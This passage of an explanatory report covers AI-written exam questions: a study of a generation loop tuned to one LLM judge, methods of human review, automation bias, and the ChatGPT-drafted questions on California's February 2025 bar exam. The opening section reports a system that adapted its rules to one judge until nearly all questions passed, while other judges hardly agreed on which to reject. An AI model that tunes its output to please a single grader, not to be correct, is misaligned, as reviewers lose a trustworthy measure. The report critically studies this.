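4. Software turns the judge's complaints into rules and adds the most relevant ones to later prompts, along with examples of accepted and rejected questions.

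By the final run, the system had collected 44,844 rules. In that run, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 9,074 questions, and 97.8% of them passed. The pass rate was 99.1% for ordinary multiple-choice questions and 96.5% for fill-in-the-blank questions.

Because the system had spent weeks adapting to this judge, Chen and colleagues also gave a sample of 390 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B without showing them the original verdicts. These models accepted 96, 97 and 100 of 100 multiple-choice questions from the final system, so the pass rate remained high. But they hardly agreed with the original judge on which questions to reject. Agreement across all question types was about 0.13 at the real failure rate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three models also agreed poorly with one another, and the original judge reversed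 its own decision on 6.2% of the multiple-choice questions that it scored more than once.

The loop itself had little measured benefit for multiple-choice questions. About a dozen fixed rules kept the pass rates of both of the strongest models at 98% or higher without any tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that because the model writes both the options and the key, the judge mostly checks whether they fit together. This explanation applies to every LLM judge of such questions. A fill-in-the-blank question has to list every answer that a student might reasonably give, with no options to limit them. On these questions, four rounds of extra rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 89% to 93.2%, after which it levelled off.

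No human experts reviewed the questions and no students answered them, so the 97.8% is a pass rate with one judge and can't be converted into an error rate.

The researchers also tried to train a smaller model to copy the judge, using about 40,000 of its verdicts. The first version's verdicts matched the judge's on 93.4% of new questions, but passing every question would have matched on 93.3%, and the model caught only 8.3% of the questions the judge had failed. Later versions caught as many as 63%, but by then the judge had failed only 15% of the questions they rejected.

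## Checking generated questions with human reviewers

Most guides to AI-written questions recommend expert review, which is often the only check a question gets. AI MedEd Observatory's *What can AI do for generating MCQs?* (2026), a guide for medical teachers, notes that nearly half of the 71 studies Kıyak and colleagues reviewed relied on experts alone and never tried the questions on students.

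### The full procedure

The Observatory's guide recommends a sequence of steps that starts with planning the content and ends with a student trial. The version below adds a step in which someone answers each question without seeing the answer key.

| Step | What people do | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the content | List the topics, the number of questions on each and the kind of thinking wanted | Gaps in coverage, off-topic questions, duplicates |
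| 2. Draft | Have the chatbot write more questions than the test needs | None, but spare drafts make it easier to reject weak ones |
| 3. Answer blind | A subject expert answers each question without seeing the key or the explanation | Wrong keys, no correct option, unclear stems, missing diagrams |
| 4. Check each distractor | Write down why it is wrong and which mistake would lead a student to it | Second correct answers, implausible distractors |
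| 5. Try it on students | Include the question in a test without counting it | Misreadings that experts don't foresee |
| 6. Analyse the answers | Calculate difficulty, discrimination and the share choosing each option | Wrong keys the expert missed, distractors nobody picks |
| 7. Repair or remove | Fix the question and repeat steps 3 to 6, or drop it | Faults that the repair introduced |

Step 3 finds most wrong keys with little extra checking. Suppose 100 four-option questions include six wrong keys, and the expert can answer 95% of questions correctly. The expert will disagree with nearly all of the six wrong keys and about five of the correct ones, which leaves about 11 questions to look up. An expert who reads the key and its explanation first has to notice the error while reading an explanation that supports it.

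An expert reviewer can still make the same error as the AI. Someone who learned the old classification of seizures will agree with an answer key that uses it, so a reviewer also has to check the date of the source.

After a reviewer answers a question without seeing the key, the explanation needs a separate check, because a correct key can come with false reasons. A colleague who doesn't know the subject can help find clues in the wording by taking the test. On 40 four-option questions, that person should get about 10 right by guessing. A score of 16 or more would happen by chance only about one time in 40, so it suggests the wording gives answers away.

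The University of Antwerp's guide for its teaching staff suggests generating and checking questions in stages. The teacher asks the chatbot for stems and checks them, then does the same for the correct answers, the distractors and the explanations. The teacher can then catch an error in the answer key before the model writes distractors and an explanation to fit it. The guide also suggests asking for five distractors when the question needs three, and keeping the best three.

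### What reviewers catch and miss

*Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* quotes faculty reviewers who found serious faults. One called a question's answer "totally incorrect as initially written", another found two options that could both be right, and a third thought the wrong options were "essentially the same thing". One reviewer discarded a question because it did not match newer guidelines.

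Some faults are visible only to people who know local practice. In the Saarland study, *Can students identify AI?*, an expert panel rejected 18.2% of the generated questions. It also found distractors that described family doctors referring patients to specialists for abdominal ultrasound scans, which family doctors there commonly do themselves. Such distractors teach students a false idea of the job even if the marked answer is correct.

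Students' answers can expose faults that reviewers have let through. *Development of a competency-based formative progress test with student-generated MCQs* describes a test that 469 students at eight medical schools took in November 2013, years before generative AI chatbots were in use. Students had written 118 of the 144 questions, and instructors had written the other 26. Statistical analysis of the answers flagged 31 questions as too easy, too hard or poor at separating strong students from weak ones. Experts reviewed those 31 again, accepted a second answer as correct for five and removed four.

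At least nine of the 144 questions (6%) had a fault that was found only after the test. The true number may be higher, because a question with two correct answers can still have normal statistics. Instructors wrote two of the five questions that had a second correct answer.

Editing a question for accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will work. Sze and colleagues edited family medicine questions one by one, and not all of them worked. Panels also reviewed the AI-written questions on California's bar exam.

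### Whether teachers edit the drafts

Review works only if the reviewer reads critically. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. *AI-assisted MCQ creation increases item-writing flaws through automation bias* (Menze, Radović and Seidel, 2026) describes a study in which 19 teachers wrote 152 questions. Moore and Diana report that the questions written with AI support had more flaws and that teachers interacted less with them.

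That is what automation bias would look like, but Moore and Diana list three weaknesses that limit the causal claim:

- All the teachers did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference.
- Teachers chose for themselves whether to edit. Those who edited may have been more careful anyway, or may have had worse drafts.
- Software counted the flaws, and it makes mistakes.

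The third weakness, a large one, is the accuracy of the software's labels. On 30 questions that people also rated, the labels differed from the human consensus on 16% of the yes-or-no decisions, compared with an error rate of only about 6% in SAQUET's own test. With a checklist of 19 flaws, 16% would be about three wrong labels per question. Random errors would make a difference between the two sets harder to detect, and errors that were more common on AI-style wording would bias the comparison.

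The 152 questions also carry less information than 152 independent ones would, because each teacher wrote eight on average and questions by the same person tend to be similar. If m is the number of questions per teacher and ρ is the correlation between two questions by the same teacher, n questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, the 152 questions are equivalent to about 63 independent ones.

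The design can't rule out a simpler explanation. The chatbot's drafts may have had more flaws than the teachers' own, and the teachers may have edited them about as carefully as they would edit a colleague's. Less editing alone doesn't show automation bias, since a good draft needs less of it. A direct test would give teachers drafts with known flaws, tell half the teachers that a colleague wrote them and half that an AI did, and count the flaws each group removed.

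### Two panels that disagreed

Reviewers may also disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Iembo and colleagues, who had first agreed on how to apply the criteria, saw an overall gain from ChatGPT's revisions, but their outside evaluators did not.

Training may have made the authors better at noticing real improvements, or they may have been more inclined to see improvements because the study was their own. Moore and Diana point out that both the training and the choice of reviewers changed at once, so the study can't separate these explanations.

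An online summary by the AI company OwnYourAI, *ChatGPT as a tool for reviewing multiple-choice questions in the health sector*, reports that neither panel knew which version it was rating, which makes simple favouritism less likely. It also reports that the prompt gave ChatGPT the same 38 criteria that the raters used, so a higher score may mainly reflect that the model followed the list. No students answered the questions, so it is unknown whether the revisions measured knowledge any better.

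Reviewers should agree on the criteria before they start, for example by rating the same ten questions separately and discussing where they differ. Even experts may need this, since the four who rated the Cologne questions hardly agreed with one another.

### Distrust of the AI label

Some people rate AI-written questions lower just because of the label. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports a June 2025 study in which 145 second-year medical students in Bonn answered 40 neurophysiology questions, half written by a lecturer and half by ChatGPT-4o. The researchers told students that the first 20 questions came from a lecturer and the other 20 from ChatGPT, but each block contained 10 from each source.

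After each question, students rated its relevance and wording from 1 to 7. They rated the wording lower when a question was labelled as ChatGPT's, whether or not ChatGPT had written it. The odds of a higher rating were 43% lower with that label, but the average wording ratings ranged only from 5.44 to 5.82, so the effect was a fraction of a point. Students also rated questions with that label as slightly less relevant. Their attitudes to AI and how much they said they knew about it made no detectable difference.

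Even this small effect may not be entirely due to the label. Every student apparently saw the same questions under the same labels, with the ChatGPT label always on the second block. If the questions in that block were worded worse, or if students were tired by then, the ratings would have fallen without any bias against ChatGPT.

Students rated the questions ChatGPT actually wrote as more relevant than the lecturer's. The researchers suggest this is because ChatGPT's questions were much easier. Students answered 77% of them correctly, compared with 48% of the lecturer's. Reviewers could also mistakenly prefer questions because they are easy.

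Reviewers who dislike AI are not necessarily careful. Taking half a point off every question labelled as AI-generated doesn't help identify the ones with wrong answer keys.

*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* compared how teachers, an AI and experts sorted exam questions by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from simple recall to more complex thinking. When teachers disagreed with the AI, only 29.4% of their choices were correct. The researchers see this as a sign of overconfidence, but also warn that AI suggestions can anchor people's judgments. Telling these teachers to trust the AI less might have made their sorting worse.

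Hiding who wrote each question would guard against bias for or against AI, and it seems feasible. In an earlier experiment by the team behind *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, participants guessed whether each question came from ChatGPT 3.5 or a person, and were right about only 57% of them. A department could mix its AI drafts with colleagues' drafts before sending them to reviewers.

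### Estimating what reviewers miss

An exam board can estimate how many faults its reviewers overlook by having two of them work separately. The estimated total is the number of faults the first reviewer finds, multiplied by the number the second finds, divided by the number both find. If one reviewer finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so an estimated four remain.

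Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding a fault are independent. Reviewers from one department probably miss the same faults, such as reliance on an outdated guideline they all follow, so the real number of remaining faults is likely higher than the estimate.

Moore and Diana propose testing the whole process by comparing four conditions:

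1. Reviewers work without help.
2. Software flags possible faults.
3. Software flags them and explains why.
4. Software suggests revisions.

For each, they would measure how many real faults reviewers remove, how many new ones they introduce and how long the work takes. Experts would also check questions that nobody had flagged. They recommend recording which suggestions reviewers reject and why, since a high acceptance rate may only reflect misplaced trust.

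### Time saved and time spent

The time AI saves depends on whether checking its questions is included. *Design Principles for AI-Supported Question Generation in Higher Education* (2026) cites estimates that writing one good question takes 45 to 90 minutes. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* reports that educators took 30 to 60 minutes to produce questions and ChatGPT took 5 to 15, but that all of ChatGPT's questions needed editing before use.

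In the Hong Kong emergency medicine study, AI made drafting about 35 times faster, but the whole job, including review, only about four times faster. The general formula is

overall saving = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that goes into drafting and s is how many times faster drafting becomes. In Hong Kong, drafting took 71 of the 96 hours without AI, so f was 0.74. A 31-fold saving in drafting would make the whole job about 3.5 times faster, and even instant drafting would make it only 3.8 times faster. The actual figure was slightly higher because the other steps also took a little less time for the AI questions. Savings of 30-fold or more are therefore believable for drafting, but not for an exam that people have properly checked.

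The savings were smaller in another example from the scoping review. Drafting clinical scenarios for practice exams took 576 person-minutes with AI and 1,190 without it, and the cost fell from £1,530 to £652.

Rejected drafts also use up reviewers' time. In the Hong Kong review, people spent nine minutes on each generated question. At St Andrews, where teachers rejected 31% of drafts, that rate would mean 13 minutes for each question they kept. At Drexel, where two thirds failed, it would mean 27 minutes. Both are well below 45 minutes, so AI would still save time.

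Nine minutes shared among six reviewers gives each person 90 seconds, which is enough to answer a question but hardly enough to check a drug dose against a current guideline. If a thorough check took 30 minutes and a third of drafts failed, each usable question would take 45 minutes of checking, and generating questions would no longer save time compared with the quickest human writers.

Software could reduce reviewers' workload by sorting drafts first. In *Scalable Human–AI Workflow for Middle School Math Question Creation*, GPT-4 wrote 5,634 questions, and educators labelled them as ready to use, in need of revision or beyond repair. A model trained on these labels was 92% accurate at removing questions beyond repair and 82% accurate at telling the ready ones from those that needed revision. Accuracy on the second task matters more for safety, because a flawed question marked as ready may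 reach students without human review. Someone also had to label enough questions to train the filter, so this approach suits publishers and exam boards better than individual teachers.

### A drafting aid or a bad idea

Most university writers on this subject see AI as a drafting aid whose output people should review. The Antwerp guide advises teachers not to wait for the technology to be perfect, but to treat its output only as a starting point. *AI-Based Assessment Tools in Pharmacy Education* reaches a similar conclusion about AI-generated exam questions, which were mostly accurate but lacked clinical nuance. In *Augment, Don't Automate*, Jongkind, Otto and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam describe a question generator that follows the medical curriculum and keeps people involved.

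In Tes' *How I use AI to build better assessments* (2026), a maths teacher recommends using AI to help find past exam papers and examiners' notes, which takes a long time otherwise. Questions that people have already written and tested avoid many of the faults of generated ones, though students may have seen them before.

*You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn't*, an Education Week opinion piece by Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026), gives five reasons for caution about using AI to build, score or interpret tests. Its warning goes beyond wrong answer keys, since a test with perfect questions can still lead to bad decisions if AI scores it or explains the results badly. *Hidden pitfalls in AI-generated MCQs*, a letter by Nghia Phu Nguyen to a medical education journal, also urges caution, but it does not reject AI altogether and treats expert review as indispensable.

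Much of this disagreement is about whether the review will happen. People who favor AI drafts assume that the reviewer knows the subject, has time and reads critically. A teacher who generates a quiz at 8 a.m. for a 9 a.m. class may have no time to review it. But that teacher might otherwise have used an unreviewed quiz from a website. A fair study would compare the AI quiz with what the teacher would have used instead, and few studies do this.

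The case for trying questions out with students before they count is much stronger for an exam that decides who passes than for a practice quiz. If a quiz has an error in its answer key, the class can discuss it and the teacher can apologise, but the same error in an exam can change someone's result.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly makes people responsible for what they produce with AI without saying how they should check it. England's Department for Education said in its 2023 policy paper on generative AI that the person who produces a document and their organisation remain responsible for its quality, whatever tools they used. This applies to quizzes that teachers generate as well as those they write by hand.

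Universities give similar guidance. Penn CETLI, the University of Pennsylvania's teaching centre, tells staff to review, evaluate and edit what AI produces, and to consider whether they have a duty to disclose its use. In its *AI Assessment Design Quick Guide*, Xavier University tells staff to revise AI-generated assessments before use, and to ask whether each one measures the intended objective and suits the level of the course. Neither instruction explains how to find a wrong answer key.

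The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three US professional bodies, call for expert review of questions, statistical analysis or both. When experts review questions, test developers should document the reviewers' qualifications and the training they received. The standards predate chatbots, but they apply to any question, however it was written.

Members of the AI group at the National Council on Measurement in Education, one of those three bodies, wrote *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024). It lists validity, reliability, transparency and fairness as the main ethical concerns and automation bias among the challenges. Because reviewers can be prone to that bias, a testing body has to check them too.

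## The AI-written questions on the California bar exam of February 2025

People normally have to pass a two-day exam to practise law in California. Half the score comes from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from five essays and a task based on a file of legal documents. In February 2025, about 4,200 people took a version with entirely new multiple-choice questions, 29 of which ChatGPT had drafted. Many candidates' computers also froze or crashed. State law then required an audit, which the State Auditor published in July 2026 as *The February 2025 Bar Exam*.

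### Six months to write an exam

The State Bar of California, which runs the exam, had always used multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that writes them for exams across the US. The State Bar's admissions fund was running out of money, and the State Bar hoped to cut costs by letting people take the exam at home. The NCBE does not allow its questions in remote exams, so the State Bar needed its own.

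The State Bar of California began looking for a supplier in January 2024, and only Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent a valid response. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) then warned Kaplan not to use its copyrighted material, which delayed the contract until August 9. That left six months to write and check the exam, whereas the NCBE may take up to three years.

Kaplan's contract called for about the same number of questions in each of seven subjects but did not list the topics within them. For contracts, torts and criminal law, the State Bar planned to reuse questions written for its exam for first-year law students. In October, staff noticed that these questions left out whole topics, including the law on police searches. The missing topics were supposed to make up half of the criminal law questions.

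Staff assumed that Kaplan was too busy to fill the gap. On October 30, they asked ACS Ventures, the firm that handled the exam's statistics, to write the extra questions. The deadline for buying the NCBE's questions passed two days later, leaving the State Bar with no alternative if its own questions turned out badly.

### How ACS Ventures wrote them

ACS had already written 14 questions with AI in autumn 2024 for a trial exam that November. It had recommended trying out 49 questions, but Kaplan's contract covered only 35.

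The State Bar described the method in its April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*. ACS wrote prompts for the topics that staff had listed and ran them through ChatGPT. ACS then edited the drafts to give them a standard structure but did not check whether they were legally accurate, free of bias or suitable for new lawyers. State Bar reviewers were supposed to do that.

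ACS's contract was for statistical work and advice. It did not mention writing questions and, unlike Kaplan's, set no rules for using AI. The admissions director had discussed AI with ACS in May 2024 and received a copy of the October request. But neither the admissions director nor the staff told the executive director, the board or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which oversees the exam's content. The auditor found that nobody still at the State Bar could say who had made the decision. The justices of the California Supreme Court did not know either, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025).

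### The checks before the exam

The State Bar's checks resembled the NCBE's but were much thinner.

| | State Bar, February 2025 | NCBE |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop questions | Six months | Up to three years |
| Review of suitability | Panels drawn from 17 people, chosen without written criteria | Committees of legal experts |
| Review of legal accuracy | One expert for all seven subjects | Two independent experts per subject, 14 in all |
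| Pretesting | 35 of the 200 questions | Every question before it counts |
| Unscored questions | 29, chosen after the exam | 25, chosen before the exam |

The panels did not know who had written each question. But staff first recruited panellists through people they knew, and kept no record of who was eligible or why. Nine worked at law schools and six had recently become lawyers. The auditor found that the State Bar had no way to show that the panels were qualified, but did not find that they were incompetent.

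The single expert had to work through the questions in eight batches, checking each one's answer key and topic and editing its wording. But 23 questions went onto the exam without this review. They came from the November trial, and the State Bar wanted to keep them unchanged so that their statistics would remain valid. That is a good reason not to edit questions after a trial, but the expert could have reviewed them beforehand. The State Bar said there had not been time.

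Twelve days before the exam, the expert finally read all 200 questions and found 60 that needed small corrections and six that might be legally wrong. The State Bar had already printed the exam and uploaded the questions, so candidates saw all 66 uncorrected. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that Leah Wilson, then the executive director, later acknowledged that nobody had copy-edited the questions and that she learned of some typos from Reddit.

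The NCBE pretests new questions by mixing 25 of them, unscored, with 175 proven ones. The State Bar had no proven questions, so it tried out 49 new ones in the November trial, which had about 4,000 participants, and used the best 35 on the February exam. The other 165 questions on the exam were untested. The trial took place a week after the deadline for buying the NCBE's questions, so the State Bar could not have switched to them even if the results had been terrible. Two of the questions that did well in the trial were among the six that the expert later thought might be legally wrong.

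### Results by source

After the exam, ACS looked for "performance issues". The State Bar published the definition and the counts in its *Appendix of Exhibits ISO Petition on February 2025 Bar Exam Scoring*. A question has a performance issue if at least one of these is true:

- Fewer than 30% or more than 80% of candidates answered it correctly.
- Its discrimination (the point-biserial correlation) was below 0.10.
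- Fewer than three of its four options each attracted at least 5% of candidates.

A performance issue is therefore a statistical warning, and a question can have one just because it is easy. The 0.10 discrimination threshold is also half the usual benchmark of 0.2.

| | AI (ACS Ventures) | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With a performance issue | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
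| With negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possibly legally wrong | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Average discrimination | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average share answering correctly | 65% | 63% | 60% |

With only 29 AI questions, the 45% is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 62%. Even so, chance would produce a gap this large with the other sources only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The difference in removals is much weaker evidence, because the AI removal rate would have been slightly below Kaplan's if ACS had removed two fewer AI questions.

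The 45% also depends on how strictly ACS applied its definition. The State Bar published full statistics for all 29 AI questions, and by the written definition 20 of them have a performance issue, not the 13 ACS counted. ACS apparently used looser limits. For the other two sources, the State Bar published these statistics only for the questions it removed, so outsiders can't recalculate their rates.

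The most serious of these warnings is negative discrimination, when weaker candidates do better on a question than stronger ones. In three of the six AI questions with this fault, more candidates chose one wrong option than the key. On one criminal law question, 58% chose option A and only 28% chose the key, B. A wrong key or a second defensible answer would produce this pattern, but so could a misleading stem.

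The expert flagged none of the AI questions as possibly legally wrong. This is weak evidence that the AI questions were more accurate, because at the rate found in the other 171 questions, a set of 29 would have no flagged questions about a third of the time. The evidence also depends on one person's judgment in a hurried final review.

That review did little to predict which questions would be removed from scoring. The expert had suggested small corrections to 7 of the 29 removed questions (24%) and to 53 of the 171 that counted (31%). Fixing the wording would have spared candidates some confusion but probably would not have prevented most of the removals.

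### How much of this was due to AI

The auditor wrote that using AI "was not inherently problematic". In October 2024, the state Supreme Court had recommended that the State Bar look into new technologies such as AI. The auditor objected that staff had introduced it without following a structured process or telling the people in charge.

Haste can't fully explain why the AI questions did worse, because Kaplan's writers also worked to tight deadlines. The two sets also differed in who worked on them. Kaplan's lawyers wrote and reviewed their questions several times before submitting them, and revised them again after the panels' comments. The AI drafts came from a statistics firm that did not check the law, and no team of lawyers was responsible for revising them. The exam therefore compared two ways of producing questions, and it can't show how ChatGPT's drafts would have performed if experienced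 lawyers had selected and rewritten them.

ACS wrote 14 of its 29 questions on criminal law, mostly to fill the gap in the first-year material. Eight of those 14 had performance issues, compared with one of the 11 first-year questions on criminal law. But the first-year questions covered different topics within the subject, which may be easier to test.

Pretesting seems to have mattered a lot. ACS wrote two questions per subject for the November trial, and 11 of the 14 reached the exam. From these numbers, it is possible to work out roughly where the pretested questions were:

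- In criminal law and torts, at least 17 of the 21 AI questions were untested, and 12 of the 21 had performance issues.
- In the other four subjects with AI questions, at least seven of the eight had been through the trial, and only one of the eight had a performance issue.

The trial selected the best questions, so those that passed could be expected to do better on the exam. AI drafts passed the trial at a higher rate than Kaplan's, with 11 of 14 accepted compared with 24 of 35. Pretesting every question would probably have caught many of the weak AI questions before they reached the exam. But the lack of pretesting does not explain why the untested AI questions were so much worse than Kaplan's, most of which were also untested.

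The other problems with the questions had little to do with AI. The typos remained because the corrections came too late, and all six questions that might have been legally wrong came from Kaplan or the first-year exam. In March 2025, before the public knew that AI had written some of the questions, people were complaining that some questions had two correct answers or none, and many blamed Kaplan, according to Daily Journal's *Bar exam committee latest to face public wrath of botched test* (2025).

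### Scoring and the pass rate

The State Bar had planned to score 175 questions, as the NCBE does. ACS first removed the 17 questions with negative discrimination, then eight more while keeping the subjects balanced. The State Bar then told ACS about six questions the expert had doubted. ACS had already removed two of them, and removing the other four left 171. Of the 40 questions with performance issues, 19 still counted towards candidates' scores, because the State Bar needed them to cover the subjects and judged that they did not harm reliability.

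The final pass rate was 65.3%, nearly double that of earlier February exams. ACS estimated that it would have been about 36% without these adjustments:

1. The Supreme Court approved a lower pass mark and estimated scores for answers left blank, which together added 22 percentage points.
2. Graders' higher mark counted when they had read an essay twice, instead of the average, which added 5.4 points.
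3. Candidates whose essays were better than their performance on the document task had that score raised, which added 1.9 points.

All of these were meant to make up for technical and administrative failures. In a survey after the exam, 53% of respondents reported crashes and 57% reported freezes. The rise in the pass rate therefore does not measure how much the AI questions hurt candidates.

The 36% pass rate does not show that the questions were sound either, even though it is close to the 33.9% of February 2024. Panels of lawyers and law teachers had judged that a minimally competent lawyer should get 129 of the 171 questions right. ACS recommended a passing mark of 120, partly because that would reproduce the pass rates of earlier years. The Committee of Bar Examiners then lowered the mark to 114 because of the disruptions.

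### One firm in several roles

ACS advised on how many questions to try out, trained and led the panels that reviewed them, wrote 29 of the questions, calculated the statistics and recommended which ones to score. The auditor said this created the appearance that one firm had influenced every stage, and the State Bar acknowledged the risk of a perceived conflict of interest.

The published numbers don't show whether ACS favoured its own questions. It removed every question with negative discrimination, including six of its own. But it also removed eight others to reach 175 questions, and none of those were its own. In criminal law, it dropped a first-year question with a discrimination of 0.04 and kept one of its own with 0.03. There may be an innocent reason, since ACS had written its questions to cover topics that the others missed. An independent statistician could have made the same choice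 without raising doubts about favouritism.

### The State Bar's defence and its critics

In its petition, the State Bar argued that the exam was still a fair measure of competence. It said that all the questions had gone through the panels and an expert, and that the bad ones had been identified statistically before anyone received a score. The 171 scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above the target of 0.80, and removing the other 29 had raised it from 0.87.

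High reliability shows that the exam ranked candidates consistently, but not that every question was sound. The expert read every question before the exam, but read 23 of them too late to change anything. The State Bar also could not compare its questions with the NCBE's, because the NCBE does not publish statistics on individual questions.

Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine, School of Law, called it "just unbelievable" that non-lawyers had drafted questions for the exam with AI, according to Newsday. Elizabeth Edwards, a librarian and lecturer at UCLA's law school, pointed out that the State Bar's own guidance warns lawyers against relying too much on AI (Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025)). In *Bar exam blunders and the crisis the State Bar continues to ignore* (2025), Basick and Katie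 Moran argue that the rushed changes to the exam, including flawed questions and an expanded list of testable law, violated state law.

Another complaint was about disclosure. When the State Bar asked the court in October 2024 for permission to change the exam, it included its contract with Kaplan, under which Kaplan would make only minimal use of AI. A commentary in the Daily Journal pointed out that the request did not mention that ACS would write questions. The State Bar acknowledged in its petition that the request had not covered questions from other sources, and blamed admissions staff for not clearly telling its leaders.

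The California Supreme Court approved the scoring on May 2, 2025, but said it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions", according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025). It also ordered the State Bar to return to the NCBE's multiple-choice questions for the July exam.

### What has changed since

The auditor's recommendations on questions apply whether people or AI write them:

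- Decide on the topics, and how many questions each needs, before anyone starts writing.
- Use one standard review process that leaves time to make corrections before the exam.
- Require a manager's approval for work that a contract does not cover.
- Have different contractors write, check and score questions, or supervise closely any firm that does more than one of these.
- Make staff report major changes to senior leaders and the governing bodies for approval.

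The State Bar agreed with all of the recommendations but disputes some of the findings, which it did not name because of a lawsuit against the company that ran the exam platform. It had already made several changes. Since November 2025, staff have needed the board's approval to draft exam questions with AI. The court approved eligibility rules for panellists in December 2025, and the Committee of Bar Examiners has approved a plan for 21 experts, three per subject.

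California may have little use for some of these reforms. In July 2026, the court decided to replace the current exam with the NCBE's NextGen Uniform Bar Exam starting in July 2028, according to California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026). It also asked for a proposal, due by February 26, 2027, for a California-specific component. If that component has multiple-choice questions, the State Bar will again have to find people to write and check them.

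Moving to the NCBE's exam gives California more thorough review and pretesting but does not remove the risk of a failed exam day. Washington State had to scrap its first NextGen exam in 2026, and the NCBE has since put $50,000 into a fund to reimburse candidates, as Hill (2026) reported in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*.
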